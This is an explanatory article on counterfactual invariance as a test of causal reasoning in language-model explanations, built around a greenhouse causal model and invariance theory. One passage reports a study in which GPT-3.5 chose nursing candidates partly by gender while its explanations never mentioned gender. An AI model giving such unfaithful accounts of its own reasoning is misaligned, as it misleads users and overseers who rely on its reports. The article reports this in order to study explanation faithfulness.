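# Counterfactual Invariance as a Test of Causal Reasoning in Language Model Explanations

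## The two-part test and the causal ideas behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, after training on a vast amount of human writing. People now ask these models to explain things such as why a patient relapsed or why the model itself ranked one job applicant above another. Such explanations are claims about causes, and counterfactual invariance is one property researchers use to check them. A system is counterfactually invariant to a factor if its output would be the same whatever value that factor were set to, with all else unchanged.

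The two-part test requires an explanation to name the same causes in the same roles, though not necessarily in the same words, when someone rewords the case or changes a detail that makes no causal difference. The explanation should also change in the right way when someone alters one real cause and leaves everything else the same except its effects. Philosophers had paired these ideas before anyone applied them to language models. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) cites Robert Nozick's view that to understand a thing, we want to know which transformations alter it and which leave it as it is. It also draws on James Woodward's view that a relationship is causal only if it continues to hold under some range of interventions.

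Fluent explanations need such a test because training rewards probable text, and, as Lopez-Paz points out, a falsehood that appears often enough in the training data becomes probable. Even a correct explanation may be repeated from that data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that passive observation alone cannot answer causal questions, but he had second thoughts in 2023 because the training text contains causal statements that a program can cite. A language model may therefore explain a dead greenhouse correctly either by working through the situation or by repeating what people usually write about dead greenhouses. Altering the situation helps to distinguish the two. Success on hard problems has not settled how the models reach their answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open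 problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026, but he still finds the science of what such models are doing "far from settled".

### A greenhouse as a causal model

Suppose a fuse blows in a greenhouse on a frosty night. The heater stops, and by morning the plants are dead. An alarm light beside the door comes on whenever the heater is off.

A causal model of this story is a set of variables with a rule for each saying how its direct causes fix its value. Five variables are enough, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

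- F: the fuse has blown. The story supplies the value, F = 1.
- N: the night is frosty. The story supplies this too, N = 1.
- H: the heater is off. H = F.
- D: the plants die. D = H and N.
- A: the alarm light shows. A = H.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) models a gas grill in the same way, with the flame depending on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depending on the flame. Every such model relies on background conditions. The grill equations hold only if there is oxygen, and the greenhouse equations hold only if frost can kill the plants. The greenhouse model omits the gardener's name because none of its rules depend on it.

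An intervention sets one variable from outside the causal model and leaves the model's other rules unchanged. In the grill example, someone might pour in kerosene and light it with a match, which sets the flame's value regardless of what the igniter does. The analyst represents this by replacing the rule for the flame with a fixed value. The change affects whatever depends on the flame, such as how the meat cooks, but not the flame's former causes, such as the gas level.

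Each edit in the second half of the test must change only one chosen cause and what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such changes "surgical" and gives an example of one that fails. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but the act of giving it has a placebo effect, and they recover. The experimenter changed who took the drug, but the drug didn't cause the recovery. An edit to a greenhouse story could fail in the same way if an electrician replaced the fuse and also left the door open to the frost.

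A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. In the greenhouse, "Had the fuse not blown, the plants would have lived" is true, because setting F to 0 while keeping the frost gives H = 0 and D = 0. "Had the light not shown, the plants would have lived" is false, because setting A to 0 leaves the heater off. The idea that causal claims rest on such conditionals became popular after David Lewis's 1973 work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), though decades of argument have cast doubt on any simple version of it.

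### Four edits to the story

With the rules written down, anyone can calculate what each edit does.

| Edit | Change to the causal model | F | N | H | D | A | What a correct explanation contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The fuse blew and stopped the heater on a frosty night, so the plants died |
| Rename the gardener | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same |
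| Tape over the light | A = 0 replaces A = H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The same |
| Make the night mild | N = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No deaths; the heater was off, but there was no frost |
| Run the heater from a backup supply | H = 0 replaces H = F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No deaths; the fuse blew, but the heater kept running |

Renaming the gardener does not change the explanation because it is a reformulation, a new description of the same causal situation. Taping over the light does change the greenhouse, but the explanation stays the same because no causal path to the deaths passes through the light.

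The mild night and the backup supply both save the plants, so a language model that merely swapped "died" for "survived" would get the outcome right in both stories. But the explanations should differ. On the mild night, the blown fuse still explains the cold heater and the glowing light, even though it does no harm. With the backup running, a correct explanation can mention that the fuse blew, but this no longer explains the state of the heater or the light. The test therefore requires the correct change in each explanation rather than just any change.

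Backups are also a problem for the simple counterfactual idea. Suppose the fuse holds and the heater runs on mains power through the frost, keeping the plants alive, while a backup is ready to start if the fuse blows. If the fuse had blown, the backup would have kept the plants alive, so their survival does not depend on the fuse. Yet the mains heating clearly kept them warm. Philosophers call this preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, Suzy breaks a window with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't.

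One repair, following a proposal by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, is to hold the backup fixed at what it actually did (nothing) and ask the question again. With the backup idle, a blown fuse would have killed the plants, so the intact fuse counts as a cause of their survival. But no definition of this type matches people's intuitions in every case. Whoever writes the answer key for stories with backups has to choose a definition, and marking a language model wrong where respectable definitions disagree would be unfair.

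Even the stability half of the test is not straightforward. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) asked language models whether one event causes another, then repeated the question in the passive voice. Their answers were reasonably consistent for causal links in the correct direction, but markedly less consistent when the question reversed cause and effect. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used small diagrams of events that trigger or block one another, and its preliminary tests found the models "quite stable" when the prompt varied. But some of this stability came from repeated errors, since OpenAI's o3-mini gave wrong or partly wrong answers on three diagrams that it had also struggled with under the original prompt.

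### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to three activities:

- Association, or seeing: what does a glowing light suggest about the plants?
- Intervention, or doing: what happens to the plants if someone covers the light?
- Counterfactual, or imagining: given that these plants died, would they have lived had the fuse held?

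A reader who works only by association will go wrong about the light, and some made-up numbers show how. Say the fuse blows on one night in ten and frost comes on three nights in ten, independently. Plants then die on 3% of nights. On nights when the light shows, they die 30% of the time, and on nights when it is dark they never die. Write do(A = 1) for forcing the light on and do(A = 0) for forcing it off:

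P(D = 1 | A = 1) = 0.30 and P(D = 1 | A = 0) = 0

P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.03

The light reliably warns of danger to the plants, but changing the light does nothing to protect them. A reader who has only the first line might tape over it to protect the plants. Philosophers usually make the point with a barometer, whose reading goes with storms because air pressure drives both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability explains, setting the dial by some independent process does not affect the weather. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice. If the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, but if someone misreports the sum as 2, the chance of a zero difference stays at one in six.

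The four edits differ in how well they expose this reader's mistake. Taping over the light exposes it because the reader expects the plants to live, but they die. The mild night also exposes it because the light glows but the plants stay healthy. With the backup supply, the light goes out and the plants live, so the reader predicts the outcome correctly for a bad reason. Someone who ran only that edit and scored only the outcome would learn nothing about whether the reader understood the heater.

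An association can even have the opposite direction from the causal effect. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. If officials gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, but it appears to help because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that occurs only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease.

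A counterfactual question about the same patients is different again. Of those who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug. This figure comes from the full set of rules, and no experiment can check it directly because nobody can go back and treat those patients. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information from a lower level almost always leaves questions at the higher levels unanswered.

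"Why did these plants die?" is a counterfactual question. Answering it requires some knowledge of the wiring, however many records of lights and dead plants are available. A story written for the test can supply that knowledge, giving a language model everything it needs to work out the answer.

### Explaining an event and explaining an answer

An event explanation, like those of the greenhouse so far, is a language model's account of why something happened in the world or in a described scenario. The relevant causal rules are those of that world or scenario. A self-explanation is a language model's account of why it gave an answer or what state it is in. The relevant causal system is then the model's own answering, in which the prompt is a cause and the answer is an effect.

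A detail can be irrelevant in one system and decisive in the other. Suppose a language model names the fuse as a cause when the story mentions the alarm light, but names only the frost when the story leaves the light out. The light did not kill anything, so it does not belong in the event explanation. But the story's mention of it helped produce the model's answer, so a self-explanation that left it out would be unfaithful, meaning that it would not report what produced the answer. That self-explanation could still be plausible, which means only that it sounds right to a reader.

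In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of this from GPT-3.5, now an old model. They described two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and asked which was better qualified. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had been as irrelevant as the explanations implied, the 26-year-old, now a man, should have stayed ahead. Instead, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still did not mention gender. Each explanation would have seemed sensible on its own, and the bias was visible only when the two cases were compared.

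Researchers have begun to draw causal models of how language models produce answers. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) maps how concepts in a text lead a language model to its prediction, in tasks such as disease diagnosis and sentiment analysis, whereas earlier work used language models to recover causal graphs of the outside world. Unlike in the greenhouse story, the researcher isn't given the rules. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's levels to this problem. Experiments that alter a language model's internal workings can support claims about average effects over a set of prompts. But without controlled supervision, researchers largely cannot verify claims about what the model would have produced for one particular prompt under a change that nobody made.

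Selective edits are also harder to make here. One common method is to plant a cue in the prompt that hints at one of the answer options, then check whether the cue affects the self-explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a problem with its own version of this method, which kept the answer being explained fixed and switched the cue to a different option. The switch changed which option the cue named, as intended, but it also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer, so either change could have caused a difference in the explanation.

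## When a change is causally irrelevant to an explanation

The tester has to decide which changes make no causal difference before running the first half of the test. This is easy in the greenhouse example because none of its rules involve the gardener's name or let the alarm light affect the plants. Most stories don't state their causal rules, and in some of them a detail that causes nothing can still give a careful reader good reason to change the explanation.

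### A definition of causal irrelevance

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, count X as causally irrelevant to Y, given Z, if changing X never changes Y while Z stays fixed. To state this exactly, write Y(x, z, w, u) for the value Y takes when interventions set X to x, Z to z and W to w. Here W is any set of other variables, and u stands for the background conditions. X is irrelevant to Y, given Z, if for every choice of W:

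Y(x, z, w, u) = Y(x′, z, w, u) for all x, x′, z, w and u

In words, no change to X makes any difference to Y, whatever the background conditions and whatever values someone forces on the other variables.

The definition has to cover every setting of the other variables because otherwise some causes would pass as irrelevant when their effects cancel out. For example, a hall light might have a switch at each end and be on whenever the two switches match. If a rod joins the switches so that they always move together, flipping the first never changes the light. But if the second switch is held still, flipping the first turns the light on or off. Galles and Pearl use an abstract version of this example to show why the definition needs this requirement.

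A causally irrelevant change must leave both the outcome and the way its causes produce it unchanged. Blowing the fuse in a greenhouse with a backup power supply is therefore not causally irrelevant. The plants survive either way, but what keeps them alive is different.

Galles and Pearl also define a weaker notion, on which X is irrelevant if changing it leaves the probability of Y the same:

P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x′), do(z))

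Anything irrelevant in the strict sense is also irrelevant in the weaker one, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a greenhouse might contain equal numbers of ferns and cacti, where all the ferns die without a certain plant feed and all the cacti die with it. Half the plants die either way, so the feed is irrelevant to the death rate, but it determines whether each plant lives or dies. Explaining why one particular fern died therefore requires the strict notion.

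Under the strict notion, changes that are irrelevant separately are also irrelevant together. If diet makes no difference to a rat's tumour while exercise stays constant, and exercise makes no difference while diet stays constant, then changing both makes no difference either. A tester can therefore combine irrelevant edits in the same story, such as renaming the gardener and taping over the light.

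The second, less intuitive result is that relevance does not always pass along a chain. Suppose plants die below freezing and an unheated greenhouse falls to −5°C. The heater adds ten degrees and a reading lamp adds one. The lamp affects the temperature and the temperature affects the plants, but the lamp does not affect the plants, because they freeze at −5°C or −4°C without the heater and survive at 5°C or 6°C with it. This irrelevance depends on the numbers. If the unheated greenhouse fell only to −0.5°C, the lamp alone would keep the plants alive. The alarm light is a safer choice for an irrelevant edit, since no causal path leads from it to the plants at any temperature.

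### What a good explanation leaves out

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from the circumstances and a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known counterexamples, in which the deduction uses an irrelevant fact. In one, a witch has put a spell on some table salt, and we deduce that the salt dissolves in water from the fact that all hexed salt does. In the other, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and we deduce that he does not become pregnant from the fact that no man who takes them does.

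Each conclusion follows from true premises, but the spell does not explain why the salt dissolved, and the pills do not explain why Jones, a man, did not become pregnant. Henry Kyburg published the salt example in 1965. Wesley Salmon added the Jones example in 1971 and used both against Hempel's account of explanation. Salmon argued that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

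Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Citing an irrelevant factor therefore ruins an explanation. If a language model says that salt dissolved in water because it was soluble and under a spell, it implies that the salt might have stayed solid without the spell, which is false. This explanation is worse than one that cites only solubility, even though both cite the right cause.

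Woodward concludes that the generalisation behind an explanation must be invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the factors it mentions. It need not be a strict law. Mendel's rule that each of a pair of genes goes into half of an organism's sperm or eggs has exceptions, but biologists use it to explain how populations change. A generalisation that holds only under changes to other factors is not enough. A correlation between two effects of one cause will still hold if the price of tea in China changes, as Woodward remarks, but it breaks down when someone intervenes on either effect. "Hexed salt dissolves" remains true however often the witch casts her spell, but it fails as an explanation because the spell makes no difference to whether the salt dissolves.

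Some true causal claims explain better than others. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls a causal relationship stable to the extent that it would continue to hold if background conditions changed. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* illustrates the idea with a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who therefore cannot read. In a society that taught everyone, skin colour would have no such effect. A tester who moves a story from one country to another may therefore remove a cause's effect without changing the cause, even though the edit looks cosmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that people prefer explanations based on relationships that hold across changing circumstances.

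Woodward also distinguishes two senses in which a cause can be specific: many different settings of it produce correspondingly different effects, or it affects one thing and little else. A thermostat dial is specific to the greenhouse temperature in the first sense. The fuse is not very specific in either sense, since it has only two states and controls everything on its circuit. When a cause is specific, even a small change in its value can call for a different explanation, so a tester cannot assume that changing 18 degrees to 16 is irrelevant.

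Salmon first tried to define relevance statistically. Taking birth control pills changes the probability of pregnancy among women but not among men, for whom it is zero either way. So whether the pills are relevant depends on the person's sex, and a tester who changed "John Jones" to "Joan Jones" as a harmless renaming would make them relevant.

Salmon later decided that statistics could not capture causal relevance and turned to tracing the physical processes that lead up to an event. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, argues that this does not get rid of the irrelevant factors. If the witch touches the salt with her wand, she physically interacts with it, but the spell is still irrelevant. In Hitchcock's clearer example, a pool player chalks her cue, strikes the cue ball and sinks the eight ball. The stroke gives the cue ball both momentum and a spot of blue chalk,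 but only the momentum explains where the eight ball ended up. Relevance therefore belongs to particular properties of an event, and a physical interaction is not enough to establish it.

The chalk example also shows that causal relevance depends on which change the tester makes. Changing blue chalk to green doesn't affect the shot, but removing the chalk might, because players use it to stop the cue from slipping.

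### Clues and conversation

Galles and Pearl distinguish causal irrelevance from informational irrelevance, which holds when learning X would not change anyone's belief about Y. For example, turning off the alarm light would not save any plants, but learning that it stayed off tells a reader a lot about them.

The edited story should say why the light stayed dark. The greenhouse fuse blows on one night in ten. A reader who learns only that the light stayed dark can be certain that the fuse held, but if the reader learns that someone had taped over the light, the chance of a blown fuse is still one in ten. If the story reports a blown fuse, a dark light and dead plants without explaining the dark light, a sensible reader may suspect that something kept the heater running and look elsewhere for what killed the plants. If a language model did the same, it would be wrong to conclude that the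 model had mistaken the light for a cause of death.

Even a detail that is neither a cause nor a clue can seem important because the writer chose to include it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers are trying to be helpful and relevant. In his example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, although the passer-by never said so.

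If the greenhouse story also said that the gardener quarrelled with a neighbour that evening, many readers would immediately suspect the neighbour, even though the quarrel has no effect under the story's rules. Language models learn from text whose writers mostly followed Grice's convention, so a model that mentions the neighbour may be reading the story much as a person would. Its explanation is still wrong under the rules, but the tester is partly responsible for the mistake.

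One way to avoid this is to keep the quarrel in both versions and change only its subject, for example from football to politics. Both versions then contain the same hint that the quarrel matters, so any difference between the explanations must come from something else. Another way is to tell the model that the story lists every cause, which removes the hint.

### The question, the description and the level of detail

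"Why did the orchids die last night?" can mean different things depending on which words the speaker stresses. If the speaker stresses "orchids", the question may be why they died when the pansies beside them survived, and the answer is that orchids cannot stand frost. If the speaker stresses "last night", the question is why they died then and not the night before, and the answer is that the heater was off. The hardiness of pansies is relevant only to the first question.

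Fred Dretske drew philosophers' attention to this effect of stress in the 1970s, and Bas van Fraassen based a theory of explanation on it, in which every why-question comes with a set of alternatives the speaker has in mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who asks why a conductor is warped may be comparing it with a straight one nearby or with its own earlier shape. Written questions have no tone of voice, so they rely partly on word order to show emphasis. "Was it the orchids that died?" has a different emphasis from "Did the orchids die?" Even switching to the passive voice, as the climate study mentioned earlier did in a rewording, can move the emphasis.

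Van Fraassen also held that context determines what kind of relation counts as explanatory. In his story, a builder wanted a tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's desire for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. They also objected that if context can supply any relation at all, then someone could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Their reply is compatible with van Fraassen's first point, that people's interests determine which question they ask. Once they have fully specified the question, the causal facts can determine which answers are relevant. A test can therefore rely on the causal facts to judge relevance, as long as the tester states the alternatives.

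Rewording can also change how a cause is described without changing which event is meant. Donald Davidson held that causation relates events however they are described, but that explanation depends on the description. In one of his examples, a hurricane causes a catastrophe, and newspapers report the two on different days. The event reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper therefore caused the event reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, but saying so doesn't explain why the catastrophe happened.

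If a tester replaced "the fuse blew" with "the event on line four of the electrician's log took place", the causal facts would stay the same, but the reader would lose information needed to explain the deaths. The same problem comes up in marking. Before comparing two explanations, the marker has to decide whether "the fuse blew", "the circuit failed" and "the heater lost power" name one cause or successive steps.

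Some causal descriptions are true but too narrow. Woodward discusses a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else, which pecks at a scarlet target. On Woodward's minimal standard, the scarlet colour caused the peck, but saying that the red colour caused it is more informative, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target. Changing scarlet to maroon is therefore an irrelevant edit, while changing it to blue is a relevant one, so a tester cannot classify "the colour" as relevant or irrelevant without naming both colours. Testing only two values can also mislead. In a variation by the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, the only options are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not cyan, which does not show what it would do with maroon or green.

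Woodward calls the relation between scarlet and red conditional irrelevance. A detailed factor is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if it can make a difference in general, but makes none when a broader factor is held fixed. As long as the target is red, its exact shade doesn't affect the pecking. Similarly, at a given temperature, the movements of a gas's individual molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour.

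A factor that is causally irrelevant to one outcome may matter to another. A cracked pane might let the cold in faster, so that the plants die at two in the morning instead of four. The crack then affects when the plants died, but not whether they were dead by breakfast. Woodward uses a similar case from population genetics for another purpose. If a population mates at random and nothing else disturbs it, the proportions of its genetic types settle after one generation, whatever mix of gene variants it began with. The starting mix determines the proportions at which they settle, but not whether they settle. If a language model mentions the starting mix, a marker needs to know whether the question was about the proportions or about whether they settle to judge if that is a mistake.

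### Nozick's argument and its use for language models

One reason to expect an explanation to survive irrelevant changes comes from Robert Nozick's 2001 book *Invariances*, which argues that invariance is what makes a fact objective. As Lopez-Paz sets out the argument, people ordinarily expect an objective fact to be accessible from different angles, to allow agreement between observers, and to hold regardless of what anyone believes or hopes. Nozick thought invariance explained all three. If a fact stays the same under every admissible transformation, such as a change of observer or measuring method, it does not depend on any of the things that were changed. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about an object's length but agree about the space-time interval, a certain combination of distance and time, so by Nozick's standard the interval is objective and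 the length is not.

The difficulty is deciding which transformations are "admissible". Nozick did not think anyone could list the right ones in advance, and he expected scientists to revise their views of the facts and the transformations together. Lopez-Paz also quotes van Fraassen's principle that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution, which is close to the first half of the two-part test. Van Fraassen added that identifying a problem's relevant features amounts to defining which changes leave it essentially the same.

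A tester who calls an edit irrelevant is assuming something about the causes. This assumption is correct by definition in an invented story, but it may be wrong for a real event. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so a tester then would have treated a patient's stomach bacteria as irrelevant. An explanation that changed with the bacteria would have failed the test, although bacteria turned out to cause many ulcers.

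Lopez-Paz uses a small numerical example to show why invariance might nonetheless lead to causes. Let Y equal its cause X₁ plus some noise, and let X₂ equal Y plus some noise, so that X₂ is an effect of Y, much as the alarm light is an effect of the heater going off. Different environments make X₁ and the noise in Y more or less variable, by an amount e. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is simply X₁ in every environment. The best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies it by

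e² / (e² + ½)

which is about 0.67 when e is 1 and 0.95 when e is 3. The relationship with the cause stays the same while the relationship with the effect shifts. Even so, Lopez-Paz acknowledges limited evidence that a training method based on this idea does better than ordinary training.

Lopez-Paz proposes treating the context of a question to a language model as the environment. A user asks the model which perspectives might change the answer, has it answer from each one, and then asks it what all the answers have in common. For example, the model might consider a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, then as a haematologist, then as an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. This procedure changes the setting in which the model answers, whereas the usual consistency check asks the same question repeatedly and takes the majority answer.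 He offers the procedure as a sketch, without experiments.

The two proposals differ because each environment in the numerical example changes the system that produces Y, whereas telling a language model to answer as an endocrinologist changes nothing about the patient. If the diagnosis stays the same under every persona, that is good evidence that it does not depend on the framing of the question, but the model may still have the wrong cause every time.

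The most serious objection is that a mistaken explanation can also stay the same across contexts. A language model trained only on medical writing from before 1980 would blame ulcers on stress and acid whether it answered as a surgeon, a nurse or a pharmacist. Lopez-Paz imagines training data that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" until "Berlin" becomes the likeliest answer. People would reject the claim, he argues, because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it. But that defence requires independent sources, and he concedes that the contexts of a single model are not independent. Comparing them can reveal the effects of framing but not errors that run through all of the training data. To find such errors, he recommends using other models, outside documents or experiments. Different models trained on similar data could share the same error, so of these only experiments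 would reliably have exposed the mistake about ulcers.

### What to settle before calling an edit irrelevant

Suppose a tester wants to use the colour of the gardener's coat as an irrelevant detail in the greenhouse story. Several decisions belong in writing before the model sees either version:

- The question asks why the orchids were dead by seven in the morning when they had been alive the evening before. Asking what happened to them would leave both the outcome and the contrast open.
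- The causal model lists every variable and rule, along with the range of nights it covers. No path leads from the coat to the orchids under any of them.
- The coat is green in one version and brown in the other. Making it thick in one version and thin in the other would give the reader a clue about the frost.
- Both versions mention the coat in the same sentence, so neither gives it more prominence.
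- The marking guide says which phrases count as naming the fuse, the heater and the frost, and whether an explanation loses marks for mentioning the coat without blaming it.

For an edit to the alarm light, the tester would also have to write into the story how the light came to be dark.

The timing of this judgement matters because a tester can make almost any detail look relevant after seeing the explanation. If the explanation changes with the colour of the gardener's coat, a tester who had not already judged the colour irrelevant could decide that brown suggests an older gardener, who might have forgotten to check the heater.

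For self-explanations, nobody can specify the second item on the list in advance. Whether the colour of the coat affects a language model's answer depends on the model, so the tester has to run both versions many times to find out.

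## Counterfactual invariance as a mathematical condition

Testing whether the colour of the gardener's coat affects a language model's answer requires an exact definition of "no effect". *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives one for predictors, which are programs that read a text and label it as, for example, "helpful" or "unhelpful". An explanation is not a label, so the definition needs some additions before it fits the two-part test.

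### The definition

Take any two values of a factor Z, written z and z′. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z when

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

holds almost everywhere, whichever two values were taken.

In the first example from Veitch and colleagues, X is the text of a product review, Z is its sentiment, and the predictor f predicts the label Y, the number of site users who voted the review helpful. X(z) is the text that would have existed if the sentiment had been z and all else had stayed fixed. If z is positive and z′ is negative, X(z) and X(z′) might be "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!", and f must give both the same label. "Almost everywhere" permits exceptions only if their total probability is zero.

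X(z) also includes any other changes to the text that the change in Z would cause. A delighted customer may write a longer and more detailed review, so if the same customer had been annoyed, the text might have been shorter as well as ruder. Swapping one adjective only approximates that text. In the greenhouse story, the colour of the coat affects nothing else, so swapping "green" for "brown" produces exactly the right pair of texts.

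For a real review, only one of the two texts ever exists, so nobody can check the definition directly on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues instead looked for a pattern that every invariant predictor must show in such data.

### What the predictor may use

They divide the text into parts according to what causes what:

- Sentiment does not affect some of the text, such as which feature of the shoes it discusses. This part may influence the votes.
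- Sentiment affects some of the text in ways that do not influence the votes, such as a cheerful sign-off that readers skip.
- Sentiment affects the rest in ways that do influence the votes, such as the extra detail from a delighted customer.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to sentiment exactly when its output depends only on the first part. The proof covers any discrete Z, such as positive or negative sentiment. Invariance can make predictions worse. The extra detail makes a review more helpful, but an invariant predictor has to ignore it because it came from the reviewer's enthusiasm. Veitch and colleagues show that such information can be useful in every setting where the predictor might be used, so invariance is not always worth having.

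### Which independence follows

In the second example, Z is a film's genre and Y is the star rating a reviewer gives it. A predictor fails the condition if changing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, to "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the rating it predicts. The label causes the text here, because a film reviewer forms an opinion before writing. In the product review example the text causes the label, because readers vote on a review after reading it.

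The main theorem gives the statistical pattern for each case. The notation f(X) ⊥ Z means that the predictions are independent of Z, so they have the same distribution for every value of Z.

| Causal direction | Why Y and Z may be associated | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | A common cause, with no selection of the data | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Text causes label | Selection of the data, with no common cause | f(X) ⊥ Z among texts with the same Y |
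| Label causes text | Either | f(X) ⊥ Z among texts with the same Y |

The second row requires the further assumption that, once Z and the part of the text unaffected by Z are known, the rest of the text gives no more information about Y.

A hypothetical example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only if they are excellent. As a result, 90% of the horror reviews are favourable, against 60% of the romantic comedy reviews. A predictor that reads each reviewer's opinion perfectly and ignores genre will label those same percentages as favourable. Its predictions are associated with genre, although changing the genre would never change a prediction, so requiring equal rates overall would penalise an invariant predictor. Among favourable reviews alone, it gives the same label to both genres, as the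 theorem requires.

The reverse mistake is possible with helpfulness votes. Suppose book buyers write cheerful reviews and also vote "helpful" freely. Among reviews with many votes, those for other products needed better writing to earn them. Within that group, good writing is therefore associated with a less cheerful tone, even if the two are unrelated overall. A predictor that relies on writing quality would fail the conditional test but pass the simple one.

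Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem by training BERT, an early language model, with a penalty for violating one or the other independence condition. In one experiment, they attached meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" so that the suffix correlated with the review's score, then swapped the suffixes. The swap changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and at least 2.8% with the other penalty. On real reviews whose product category had shaped the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

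### Independence without invariance

A predictor can pass the right independence test and still not be invariant. One example is a predictor that labels positive reviews of shoes and negative reviews of hats "helpful" and the other two types "unhelpful", when all four types are equally common.

| Product | Sentiment | Share of reviews | Prediction | Prediction had the sentiment been reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
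| Shoes | Positive | 25% | Helpful | Unhelpful |
| Shoes | Negative | 25% | Unhelpful | Helpful |
| Hat | Positive | 25% | Unhelpful | Helpful |
| Hat | Negative | 25% | Helpful | Unhelpful |

The predictor labels half of the positive reviews helpful and half of the negative ones, so f(X) ⊥ Z holds exactly. But reversing the sentiment changes the prediction for every review. The changes cancel out in the totals, as they did in the previous section, where the plant feed killed the cacti and saved the ferns without changing the death rate.

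The independence is therefore necessary for invariance but not sufficient. It describes how predictions are distributed over many texts, whereas invariance must hold for each text. Veitch and colleagues add that independence in the data may not even show that Z has no average effect, because the data may lack some values of Z, or an unrecorded common cause of Z and X may hide the effect.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that predict what will happen after an action. The proof uses a round, symmetrical cloud of points. Rotating the cloud moves nearly every point but leaves the overall shape unchanged, so no measure that depends only on the shape can detect the rotation.

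Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out how much the independence guarantees by considering every way a two-valued output can depend on a two-valued Z. In the review example, the predictor can treat each text in one of four ways: call it helpful whatever the sentiment, call it unhelpful whatever the sentiment, follow the sentiment, or do the opposite. The independence holds whenever the last two types are equally common. These two types could make up none of the reviews, which is full invariance, or all of them, as in the table.

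To put this in symbols, let p be the share of reviews labelled unhelpful under each sentiment, and λ the share labelled unhelpful under both. The share of reviews whose label would survive a change of sentiment is

P(f(X(0)) = f(X(1))) = 1 − 2p + 2λ

The data fix p, but λ can be anything from the larger of 0 and 2p − 1 up to p. When p is one half, the share of labels that stay the same when the sentiment changes can be anything from 0 to 1. The range narrows as p moves away from one half. If the predictor labels 90% of reviews unhelpful under either sentiment, at least 80% of the labels must stay the same. This minimum depends on the 90% rate, since Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences sets any limit by itself.

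They also prove that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random from this set has no chance of being invariant, just as a random point on a line segment has no chance of being the exact midpoint. This is a good reason not to infer invariance from independence. The result does not rule out achieving invariance, because engineers do not pick predictors at random, and a predictor that is very nearly invariant may be good enough.

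Their last result is that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant predictors are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every variable, only a constant predictor, which gives every input the same output, is invariant. Exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, if a positive sentiment always added exactly two sentences to a review, a predictor that checked only whether the number of sentences was odd or even would be invariant, but it would not be if the sentiment added three.

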